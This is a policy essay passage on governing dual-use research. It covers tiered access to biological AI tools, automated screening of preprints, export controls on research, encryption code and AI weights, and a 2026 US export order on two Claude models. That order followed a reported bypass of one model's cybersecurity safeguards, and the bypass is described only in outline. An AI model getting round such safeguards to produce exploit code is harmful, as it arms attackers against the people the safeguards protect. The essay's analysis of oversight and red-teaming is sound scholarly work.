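The Science paper restricted the data behind one finding. Some biosecurity specialists now want to apply the same idea to the data and software on which biological AI depends. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a policy article in Science, covers the data, and NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) covers the tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the two and treats them as complementary ways of deciding who may use these systems and on what conditions.

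NTI proposes setting the level of access according to the tool's risk, with criteria for deciding which users are legitimate and ways of verifying them. It argues that managed access makes illegitimate use less likely and gives the developer a basis for overseeing what approved users do. Oversight is the stronger reason for restricting tools instead of papers, because the operator of a hosted tool can see the requests it receives, as OpenAI could with GPT-3, while a journal can't see what subscribers do with an article.

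Restricting access to training data can keep a capability out of future models, but it does nothing about models already trained on the data or copies people have already downloaded. Most older biological data are public, so the best candidates for graded access are new datasets, especially those that measure how changes to a pathogen alter its behaviour. Funders and laboratories have to decide on access before the first release, because the data may already be on a public server by the time a journal editor sees the paper.

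Deciding who counts as a legitimate user is likely to cause the most argument. Tests based on an applicant's institution are easy to run, but they favour large universities in rich countries. The WHO group faced a similar problem in 2012, when it considered what countries that had supplied virus samples would think if they couldn't see the results. A scheme that denies data to the laboratories that collected it would meet the same objection.

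*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler division, with open summaries of every study and controlled access to high-risk methods. This is close to what the biosecurity board recommended for the H5N1 papers, but the paper also shows that such a division would be much harder to apply routinely.

Researchers examined 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints (papers that have not been through journal review). A keyword search for dangerous agents, techniques and policy terms narrowed these to 2,361. An AI model, GPT-4.1, then scored the 1,000 most recent from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, based on their titles and abstracts. The researchers flagged the 232 papers (23.2%) with an average score of at least 3 on one or more criteria.

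That percentage applies only to papers that the keyword search had already picked out. If the other 1,361 papers it picked out were similar, the flagged share of all the preprints would be about 1%. The scoring was also unstable. A second model gave the same 1,000 papers an average score of 0.19 across all the criteria, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1's scores from repeated runs were not consistent enough on any of the 17 criteria to meet the usual standard for reliable conclusions. No experts checked the flags on a large scale. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say that a flag does not indicate a usable recipe or bad intent.

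The study is still a useful warning about how many papers automated screening could restrict. Even 1% is about 25 times the rate at which Nature's editors identified dual-use papers. Some of that gap may be dangerous papers that the editors missed, but much of it probably comes from flagging papers that mention a hazard without creating one. A server that restricted every paper an AI model flagged would stretch the safety exception to cover much ordinary research on infectious disease. Using the same software to choose papers for a human to read could be a cheap improvement on having no review at all.

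### Why editors so rarely refuse

Judging by the published record, journals have rarely used their exception, and there is no sign that they have stretched it. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists the best-known disputes, over the 1918 virus, two kinds of bird flu and the synthesis of horsepox, and all of them ended in publication. It is less clear whether the editors were right. The biosecurity board reviewed only six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012. The National Academies note that some people take this as evidence that there is little dangerous research, and others as evidence that it is going undetected. Journals don't pool figures on the papers they reject or change for security reasons, so neither side can prove its case.

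Rappert gives several reasons why reviews find so little, and not all of them suggest a lack of danger. Reviewers consider one paper at a time, and most papers add only a little to what is already known, so an editor can nearly always conclude that the marginal risk is small, as OpenAI did with each successive size of GPT-2. Reviewers also tend to assume that research has benefits while demanding evidence of its risks. They have no agreed method for estimating how likely it is that some unknown person will misuse a result at some unknown time.

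Scientists withhold some findings before an editor sees them. In a 2007 survey of life scientists, nearly one in six said they had changed their research, their choice of collaborators or how they communicated results because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those invited completed the survey, and people who worry about the subject were probably more likely to answer. Even so, it suggests that scientists may apply the safety exception to their own work, where nobody records or reviews the decision, more often than editors do.

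Editors have good reasons to want the decision made earlier. At the 2008 meeting Nightingale described, they said they were uncomfortable being the only gatekeepers and asked for review from the start of a project. By the time a paper reaches a journal, its authors' careers depend on publishing it. If one editor refuses, they can submit it to another journal, as the smallpox paper's author did, or post it on a preprint server.

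In the two cases where someone did withhold details, H5N1 and botulinum, new evidence made the findings look less dangerous within two years. Two cases are too few for a rule, and the next one could go the other way, but they suggest that a journal facing an alarming paper would do better to withhold the sensitive part for a fixed period, share it with independent laboratories in the meantime, and decide again on a set date. The IBBIS arrangement makes this sharing possible. It also makes withholding easier for editors to accept, because restricting access is much milder than rejecting a paper, so journals may use the exception more often than they did when their main choices were to publish or reject.

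## Export licences for research, software and published knowledge

The Dutch government treated Ron Fouchier's bird flu manuscript as an export. It could therefore prosecute him for sending the manuscript to a journal without a licence, whereas the journal's editors could only decide whether to print it. Over the past thirty years, officials have also tried to require export licences for encryption software, hacking tools and the weights of AI models.

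### From classification to refusal

An American exporter first works out whether an item is "subject to the EAR", BIS's term for anything covered by its Export Administration Regulations. She then looks for it on the Commerce Control List, which describes sensitive goods, software and technology by their technical features. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use something, so the list can cover the instructions for making a machine as well as the machine. If she can't tell whether a description fits, she can ask BIS to classify the item.

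Next she checks the destination, the recipient and the intended use. If these require a licence and no standing waiver covers the export, she applies to BIS, which works with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Officials can grant the licence, grant it with conditions or refuse it. BIS can also notify a single company by letter that it now needs a licence, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

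An applicant has few ways to contest a refusal. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described them in an encryption case, *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, and a referred application had no deadline. An applicant who lost could appeal within the department, which had to answer "within a reasonable time", but the regulations barred court review after that. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explained that almost the only way to reach a judge was to claim that the government had violated a constitutional right.

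If an engineer in Ohio explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague, or lets him inspect it, US law treats this as an export to the colleague's country, known as a deemed export. This rule especially affects universities, which employ and teach many people from abroad. Without some protection for open science, a professor might have to check everyone's nationality before a laboratory meeting.

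### What publication protects

Two exclusions provide that protection. The first covers published information. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR (the government's online copy of the current rule), technology or software counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. The exclusion also covers a manuscript that a researcher sends to editors, reviewers or co-authors, at home or abroad, if she intends it to become public once a journal accepts it.

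The exclusion for published material has grown. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a technical handbook that cost about $500 to publish and sold for about $15,000 did not count as published, because its price exceeded the cost of copying and distributing it. The present rule, dating from 2016, includes subscriptions that anyone may buy and sets no price limit. BIS still controls two kinds of published material: some encryption software, and computer files that are ready to feed into a machine that makes a firearm or its frame.

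The second exclusion covers fundamental research that scientists are free to publish. BIS allows a temporary delay to protect patent rights, and a sponsor may check that a paper doesn't reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. Scientists lose the exclusion if they give the sponsor a veto over publication. Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory in California, warns its staff that they also lose it if they accept limits on the citizenship of the research team. The exclusion applies only to technical data, so laboratories still have to check whether equipment and samples need an export licence.

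A contract clause that restricts publication can make a university project's results subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR). If a company funds a university group to improve a sensor on the control list, and the university agrees that the company may block publication, the results lose the exclusion for fundamental research. The group may then need a licence before a foreign doctoral student can see data from her own laboratory. The exclusion applies again when the restriction expires or the company lifts it.

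Government sponsors can attach conditions of this kind too. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, guidance on research contracts, cites a 2010 Defense Department memorandum meant to stop the department from restricting fundamental research unnecessarily. The memorandum came 25 years after NSDD-189 made openness the national policy.

The rule also causes trouble for scientists who withhold results for safety. BIS notes that research results can become subject to its regulations once someone decides to restrict them. A team that withholds a gene sequence, as the Californian botulinum researchers did in 2013, may therefore bring it under export control. The team could then need a licence to share the sequence with a foreign laboratory that wants to test the claim, so withholding can involve more paperwork than publishing. Orr, writing as a biologist at BIS, drew a related lesson from H5N1 flu research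 in *How not to “run afowl” of deemed export regulations*. She advised laboratories to consider, before starting a project, whether some of its results might go unpublished.

### Encryption code as a munition

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. He had described it in a paper, in source code (program text that people can read) and in English instructions. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence to export any of the three. It dropped its claim over the paper in June 1995, four months after he sued.

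The government controlled encryption software but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output that should not reveal the original. Bernstein thought the distinction was absurd and wrote Snuffle partly in protest. The program was less than four printed pages long and could turn a hash function into an encryption system. He left the hash function out, so Snuffle could not encrypt anything by itself.

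The government had a serious reason for the controls, as officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use strong encryption to hide their messages from American intelligence. But the boundary they drew was hard to defend. They denied encryption software the usual exclusions for published information and fundamental research. They exempted printed source code but controlled the same code on a floppy disk, and they reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan.

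A federal district judge ruled for Bernstein in 1996 and again in 1997, after President Clinton had moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit upheld her ruling, two to one. The majority found that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a power to stop speech before it happens, which American courts rarely permit. The government argued that source code was different because it could control a computer. The majority answered that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations, and that text is still protected when it also has a function.

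The judges then applied conditions that the Supreme Court had set in 1965 for licensing speech. Any delay must be short and fixed, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove its case. The export rules failed the first two, so the judges did not decide whether the third applied. They also objected that officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "national security and foreign policy interests", with no further guidance. Most of these objections concerned officials' discretion and the lack of review. A licensing system with a precise test, a firm deadline and access to a court might have survived.

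The ruling lasted less than five months. In September 1999 the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In January 2000, before the rehearing could take place, the government loosened its rules to let the Commerce Department exempt publicly available encryption source code from licensing, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. The appeals court then sent the case back to the district court. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in 2003 the district judge who had earlier ruled for him decided that he no longer had standing, the legal right to bring the claim.

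Officials probably acted partly because they expected to lose again, since Bernstein had won at every stage until then. They were also under pressure from companies that wanted to sell secure software abroad, and the National Association of Manufacturers had joined the American Civil Liberties Union in a brief to the appeals court. The sequence of events doesn't show which mattered more.

### A licence for a manuscript

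Under EU Regulation 428/2009, exporters needed a permit to send listed dual-use items, including technical information, outside the European Union. The list included highly pathogenic H5 flu viruses, and sending information by e-mail counted as export. In April 2012 *Science* was ready to publish Fouchier's paper, because the American biosecurity board had withdrawn its advice to redact it. The Dutch government then told him that he needed a permit to send the manuscript to the journal. According to Enemark's *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (2017), no European government had ever required a permit for a scientific manuscript. Deliberately exporting without a permit carried a maximum penalty of six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

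Dutch officials used export law because they thought it was the only instrument available, according to *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, 2015), a presentation by a Dutch political scientist who worked on biosecurity. They held a closed meeting with scientists and security experts in The Hague. Fouchier applied for the licence under protest, and the government granted it on 27 April.

Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, then challenged the licence requirement. The regulation exempted information "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research", and Fouchier's lawyer argued that both exemptions applied because the methods were well known and the team had only wanted to understand how the virus spreads between mammals.

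In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It found that the paper went beyond known methods by identifying which genetic changes were needed, and it treated *Science*'s willingness to publish as evidence of novelty. It also decided that making the virus airborne was a practical goal and therefore not basic research. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013) reports the court's view that judges should interpret the exemptions strictly and that scientists have no right to decide whether their own work is basic.

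The court had a point about researchers classifying their own work, because those who want to publish have an interest in the result. The court's reasoning about novelty was much weaker. If a journal's interest in a finding shows that it is not yet public, the exemption protects only findings that are no longer worth publishing. Fouchier told CIDRAP that hundreds of papers a year on listed pathogens would need permits across the EU. He said the ruling did not affect his planned work on H7N9, a bird flu strain that had killed 43 people that year, because the strain was not on the list.

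In mid-2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the Haarlem ruling on procedural grounds. Fouchier had applied for a permit and received it, so he had suffered no damage and had no case. The judges did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government could demand a permit. In Arms Control Law's interview *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), van der Bruggen said the common opinion was that researchers still had to ask for a permit before publishing, and that anyone who objected should go to court before applying. Few scientists would do so, since a lawsuit could delay a paper for years.

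The Dutch government told parliament that its ministries had each acted within their own legal responsibilities and had coordinated well. But in August 2015 van der Bruggen reported that the ministries still had no common biosecurity policy and that the legal basis for licensing publications remained unclear. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had proposed a permanent advisory commission to help scientists judge such cases. The government declined in 2014 because it thought its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Both offices are part of the government, so neither could give independent advice.

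An American in Fouchier's position would have more freedom under the current US rule, because BIS treats a manuscript as published once it is submitted to a foreign journal. The Dutch government could read the paper first and decide whether to allow its publication.

Enemark objects that Dutch officials could only refuse the permit or allow full publication, when nobody could measure the risks or the benefits. He proposes a third option, a permit to send the complete findings to a list of named scientists. This would have provided a way to share the details, which was missing when the American board recommended redaction.

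### Tools for breaking into computers

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology, added controls related to "intrusion software". Its members were worried about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software as code that evades a device's defences to extract data or change how the device runs its programs. The controls applied to the systems for creating, delivering or operating that code and to the technology for developing it, but not to the code itself.

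The control on technology threatened ordinary security research. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product often writes a small program that exploits it, then explains to the company how the program works. Read literally, the rule made that explanation an export of technology for developing intrusion software. The US version that the Commerce Department proposed in May 2015 would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences.

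Because the control excluded published information, a researcher could lawfully announce a flaw to everyone, including attackers, but might need a licence to tell only the company that could fix it. The control was meant to improve security, but it would have discouraged the safest way of reporting a flaw.

Companies and researchers sent the department hundreds of comments, most of them critical. It did not adopt the proposal, and the United States went back to its Wassenaar partners to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members agreed that the control on technology would not apply to people who disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018) began putting that year's changes into American rules, but BIS did not issue its rule on intrusion tools until October 2021. That rule included a new licence exception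 for legitimate cybersecurity work.

Officials had written a definition that covered both spyware and the work of people who defend against it. They learned this from the people who would have had to apply for licences, and no court was involved.

### The weights of AI models

The control on AI model weights was the shortest-lived. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued a week before President Biden left office, introduced a licence requirement for sending the weights of the most advanced closed models to any user in any foreign country. BIS feared that such models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. It thought sending the weights abroad, even to allied countries, raised the risk of theft. It controlled the weights because a model's general design is often public, or easier to copy than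 the weights are to train.

Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not restrict the export of open model weights, partly because weights that anyone may download count as published and are therefore exempt. BIS could have removed that exemption, as it has for gun-making files, but it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. The best open models were also less capable than the best closed ones.

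ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* reports that BIS also exempted any closed model trained with less computing than the most advanced published model, so the threshold would rise whenever somebody released a larger open one. The rule took account of marginal risk, since guarding a closed model does little good if people can download a stronger one. It also let foreign developers loosen American controls, because a Chinese company could raise the threshold by publishing a larger model.

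A company could need a licence to store a copy of its secret weights abroad, but not if it had published them for everyone. BIS could defend this difference by saying that its main worry was theft of the strongest models, which were closed. That defence depends on open models remaining weaker than closed ones. If a developer published weights as dangerous as the ones BIS was guarding, the exemption would cover them and also lift the control from closed models below that level.

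Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Shortly before then, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and told its enforcement officials not to apply the original, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports. The department objected that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with countries it had placed in a second tier. Most of that objection concerned the limits on chips, so the control on weights went unenforced without much argument about its merits. In June 2026, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* still described the rule as under a policy of non-enforcement.

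The First Amendment might not protect open weights if BIS tried to license them. Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous models, argue in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that it probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also point out that the Bernstein opinion binds no court. They write that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, but the judges explicitly left that question open. Still, the judges protected source code because people write it for other people to read, and nobody reads a file of billions of numbers to learn an idea, so a developer who wanted to publish weights would have a weaker claim than Bernstein had.

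### Who made officials retreat

Neither lawsuit produced a binding answer. The American government changed its rules before the larger panel could hear Bernstein's case, and the Dutch government had already given Fouchier his permit, which was enough to defeat his claim. A licensing agency can often end a challenge by changing its rules or granting the permit, and still keep the power to demand a licence from the next person, so courts restrain such an agency mainly when it expects to lose.

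Software makers, security firms and chip exporters could all point to lost business, and officials gave way on the controls affecting each of them. Security researchers benefited because large companies happened to need the same exemption. Erasmus Medical Center had the support of many scientists but no industry, and the Dutch government conceded nothing on the principle. Commercial pressure is a poor guide to how far a control should extend, because it reflects what the control costs companies rather than how dangerous the knowledge is.

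Officials did not relax export controls just because they failed in practice. People got around the encryption controls by exporting code in printed books, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta months before anyone mentioned a licence, yet officials kept demanding permission in both cases. These failures gave critics good arguments, but officials changed course only when someone with influence used those arguments.

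Most of the American concessions are also easy to reverse, because BIS can rewrite the regulations that contain them. The law exempts most export controls from the usual duty to consult the public, so BIS did not have to publish its 2015 proposal on intrusion software for comment. If it had issued a final rule instead, security researchers would have learned about the problem only once they needed licences.

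## The June 2026 export order on two Claude models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells one business that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement applied at once, so Anthropic had no chance to object first, as security researchers had with the department's 2015 rule on intrusion software. The department had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control who could use an AI model. It withdrew the order after 18 days, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the order was lawful.

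### Three letters in eighteen days

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to vetted partners. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to bypass Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The government knew about the bypass by Friday. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that this finding led to the order.

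Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the first letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main sentence. "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for a licence before sending either model to any country or releasing it to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason. According to a customer's later complaint, described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

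The letter did not restrict American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests in passing that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but a cautious company facing penalties for any mistake would probably have done the same without a political motive.

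After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards" allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give that model to the organisations listed in an annex, or to its own or their foreign employees. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the annex covered more than 100 American institutions. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, so for a few days the more dangerous version was back in use while the public one stayed blocked. This makes more sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than Anthropic's filters.

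Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it was still working with the government on when to readmit the rest of its American and foreign partners, so officials still had a say in who received the model after the legal requirement ended.

### Two powers in one letter

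Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users or uses in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

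The statute, section 4817, can cover a whole technology, but it requires an interagency and public notice process. In a letter to Lutnick, four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The regulation allows officials to act immediately, but only against a narrow danger. Commerce seems to have relied on the statute for the order's breadth and on the regulation for its speed.

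In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, partly answered the House members when he told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. He said that is-informed letters do not need formal agreement from the other departments that review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). That may be correct for a letter under section 744.22, but it does not explain how Commerce could also rely on section 4817 without following the process that section requires.

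### Why lawyers called it new

Export law had previously covered AI models only through their weights, and those controls had never been applied in practice. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 would have required licenses to export certain weights. The June letter applied to the models themselves, which Mayer Brown calls a first. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick did not identify any item for which Claude was necessary. The regulations include "models" in their definition of technology, but that wording dates to at least 1996, long before models like these existed.

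Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds a plausible legal framework for the order but thinks it applies best to the models' weights. Customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including researchers the company needed to fix the problem. He also suggests that a model's answers could count as technology if they help someone build or operate a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This theory would justify requiring a licence for certain kinds of answers, but it is a poor basis for a letter that named two whole models without specifying any kind of answer.

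The second departure is from BIS's position on online access. In three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Cloud companies relied on those opinions, and BIS still had them on its website at the end of June 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. Fable 5 users type questions and get answers without seeing the model's weights, architecture or code.

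The government's best reply is that access does gradually transfer the technology if a foreign laboratory can ask a model enough questions to train a copy of it, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to object code, which the deemed-export rule leaves out even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to the source. The analogy is imperfect because distillation can copy general abilities and not just one program. But distillation takes an enormous number of questions, so the risk would justify limits on bulk use by suspicious accounts, while banning a single question from a Canadian paralegal does nothing to reduce it.

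The House has also treated remote access as a gap in the law. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use of controlled technology. An unenacted bill is weak evidence of what existing law means, because legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has. Still, the bill and the three opinions together leave Commerce with a lot to explain.

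The third problem was the order's geographic scope. Lutnick used a provision written for particular countries to require a licence for every country and every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no precedent for such a worldwide requirement. Officials could defend the requirement by arguing that people hide their location online or work through companies in friendly countries. This is a serious argument for checking who the customers are, but a less convincing one for a requirement that also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the company could easily identify and whom Lutnick exempted two weeks later.

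Treasury's sanctions powers would not have solved these problems. They already cover some cloud services for Russia, but the statute that grants them forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The letter gave no reasons, so the fullest early account of the government's case came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI. He said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated the bypass, which he described as giving users a working "cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the control after Anthropic refused.

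Kessler was more guarded in July and would not confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken the matter to the White House. He told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk. He said that kind of assessment was done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce that tests advanced models.

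According to Semafor, officials also worried that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) goes further and attributes the restrictions to fears that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Concern about Chinese access fits the legal ground much better than the bypass does, because section 744.22 is about diversion. It also fits the second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" before clearing a list of American institutions in that letter. It does not explain why Commerce also blocked Fable 5, which anyone could already use. The government may have had two separate worries and put both models into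 one letter.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It also argued that publicly available models could find the same flaws. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a statutory process based on technical facts.

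Anthropic published its test results on 30 June. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and the first statement had not mentioned this code. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce such code.

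Some of Anthropic's account has outside support. In Bloomberg's copy of the letter, Lutnick gives no reasons. An independent security researcher who reviewed the findings said the researchers' questions were ones that ordinary defenders would ask, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order. The comparison with weaker models rests mainly on Anthropic's own tests, and the report that CAISI found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong" comes from Anthropic's announcement. No outsider has confirmed the government's claim that Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw the model, and neither of Anthropic's statements addresses it. CAISI may well have made the assessment Kessler described, but he gave the committee no findings from it that others could check.

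Anthropic's tests, if right, settle only part of the dispute. They show that this bypass added little risk, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. But Fable 5 runs on the same model as Mythos 5, and only its safeguards keep the more dangerous abilities from the public. An official could reasonably treat a bypass found within days as evidence about those safeguards, and worry about what the next one would expose. Anthropic replies that it deliberately set its filters to block many harmless requests, and that this bypass reached only into that safety margin. Outside testers' failure to find a general bypass before the release supports Anthropic. The dispute was about how much one small failure reveals about a large system, and shutting the models down worldwide for 18 days was a very disruptive way to answer that question.

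### The case for retaliation

Critics suspected another motive, because the administration was already fighting Anthropic. In late February Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had barred government employees from using the company's technology and labelled it a "supply chain risk" after contract negotiations broke down. President Trump had also used social media to tell all federal agencies to stop using Claude. Two days after the export order, Hegseth posted that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to throw Anthropic out (Fortune, 2026). Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills.

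CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, pointed out that the government had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, then disabled it within a day of a corporate complaint. CEPA writes that officials had "cleared" the model, but Anthropic's statement describes only weeks of joint testing and no formal clearance.

In August, Judge Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the Pentagon's supply-chain label was punishment for Anthropic's public criticism and did not rest on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. But in September, a divided appeals panel in Washington held that the department was justified in citing national security for a related measure under a different law, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. Neither ruling concerned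 the export order, which came from a different department.

The evidence for retaliation at Commerce is therefore circumstantial, and some evidence points against it. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's own investors, which had little to gain by hurting the company. Officials told Anthropic during the talks that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, and they lifted them within three weeks. Anthropic was also not the only developer under pressure. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners, although the government had requested this rather than ordered it. Hostility towards Anthropic might explain why officials were so quick to use such a harsh measure, even if a real security worry prompted them to act. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis also leaves open whether the concern was legitimate or the response disproportionate.

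The House members asked Lutnick when Commerce first raised its concerns, whether it gave Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and whether it had tested every model against the same standard. The answers could settle the dispute. A record of an earlier request to fix the flaw would strongly support Sacks, and a record of officials ignoring similar bypasses in rival models would support the critics just as strongly.

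### What Anthropic promised

In his third letter, which Reuters saw, Lutnick tied the withdrawal to three promises. According to DW, Anthropic would look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the power to bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

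Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Although officials withdrew the order, ordinary users were left with a more restricted model, and security researchers lost some legitimate uses because of a fix for a gap that Anthropic considered minor.

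The company's public commitments went further than the three in the letter. It promised to give government testers access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, before a broad release. It also promised to notify officials of significant safeguard bypasses or patterns of misuse, show them its threat reports before publication, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry-wide standard. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, and none of the commitments has an end date.

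Anthropic also began drafting a scale for rating bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria: how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The first measures marginal risk. On Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would have scored close to zero on it, and a scale that both sides accepted beforehand might have prevented the shutdown. Because the companies drafting the scale will have their own models rated on it, officials can rely on the results only if the government or independent scorers do the rating.

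### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated, and one of its customers brought the legal challenge to the order. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*), asking the judge to cancel the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also planned to seek an injunction.

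Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the statute behind Treasury's sanctions, and had broken the general law on how agencies act. The export control argument looks the strongest, because the three advisory opinions support it. The sanctions argument depends on a statute that the June letter apparently did not cite. The argument from general agency law is limited by the export law's exemption from most ordinary court review, though judges can sometimes still hear a claim that officials acted entirely outside their powers.

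Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. No ruling, dismissal or later filing appears to have been made public since, so the case's status is uncertain. With the order gone, a judge would normally have nothing left to cancel and could dismiss the case as moot. Legion could reply that the government shouldn't escape review by lifting the restrictions temporarily. Its best evidence is that Lutnick reserved the power to restore them. The Dutch appeal court faced a similar problem with Fouchier's permit and declined to rule on the principle.

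### What survives a withdrawn order

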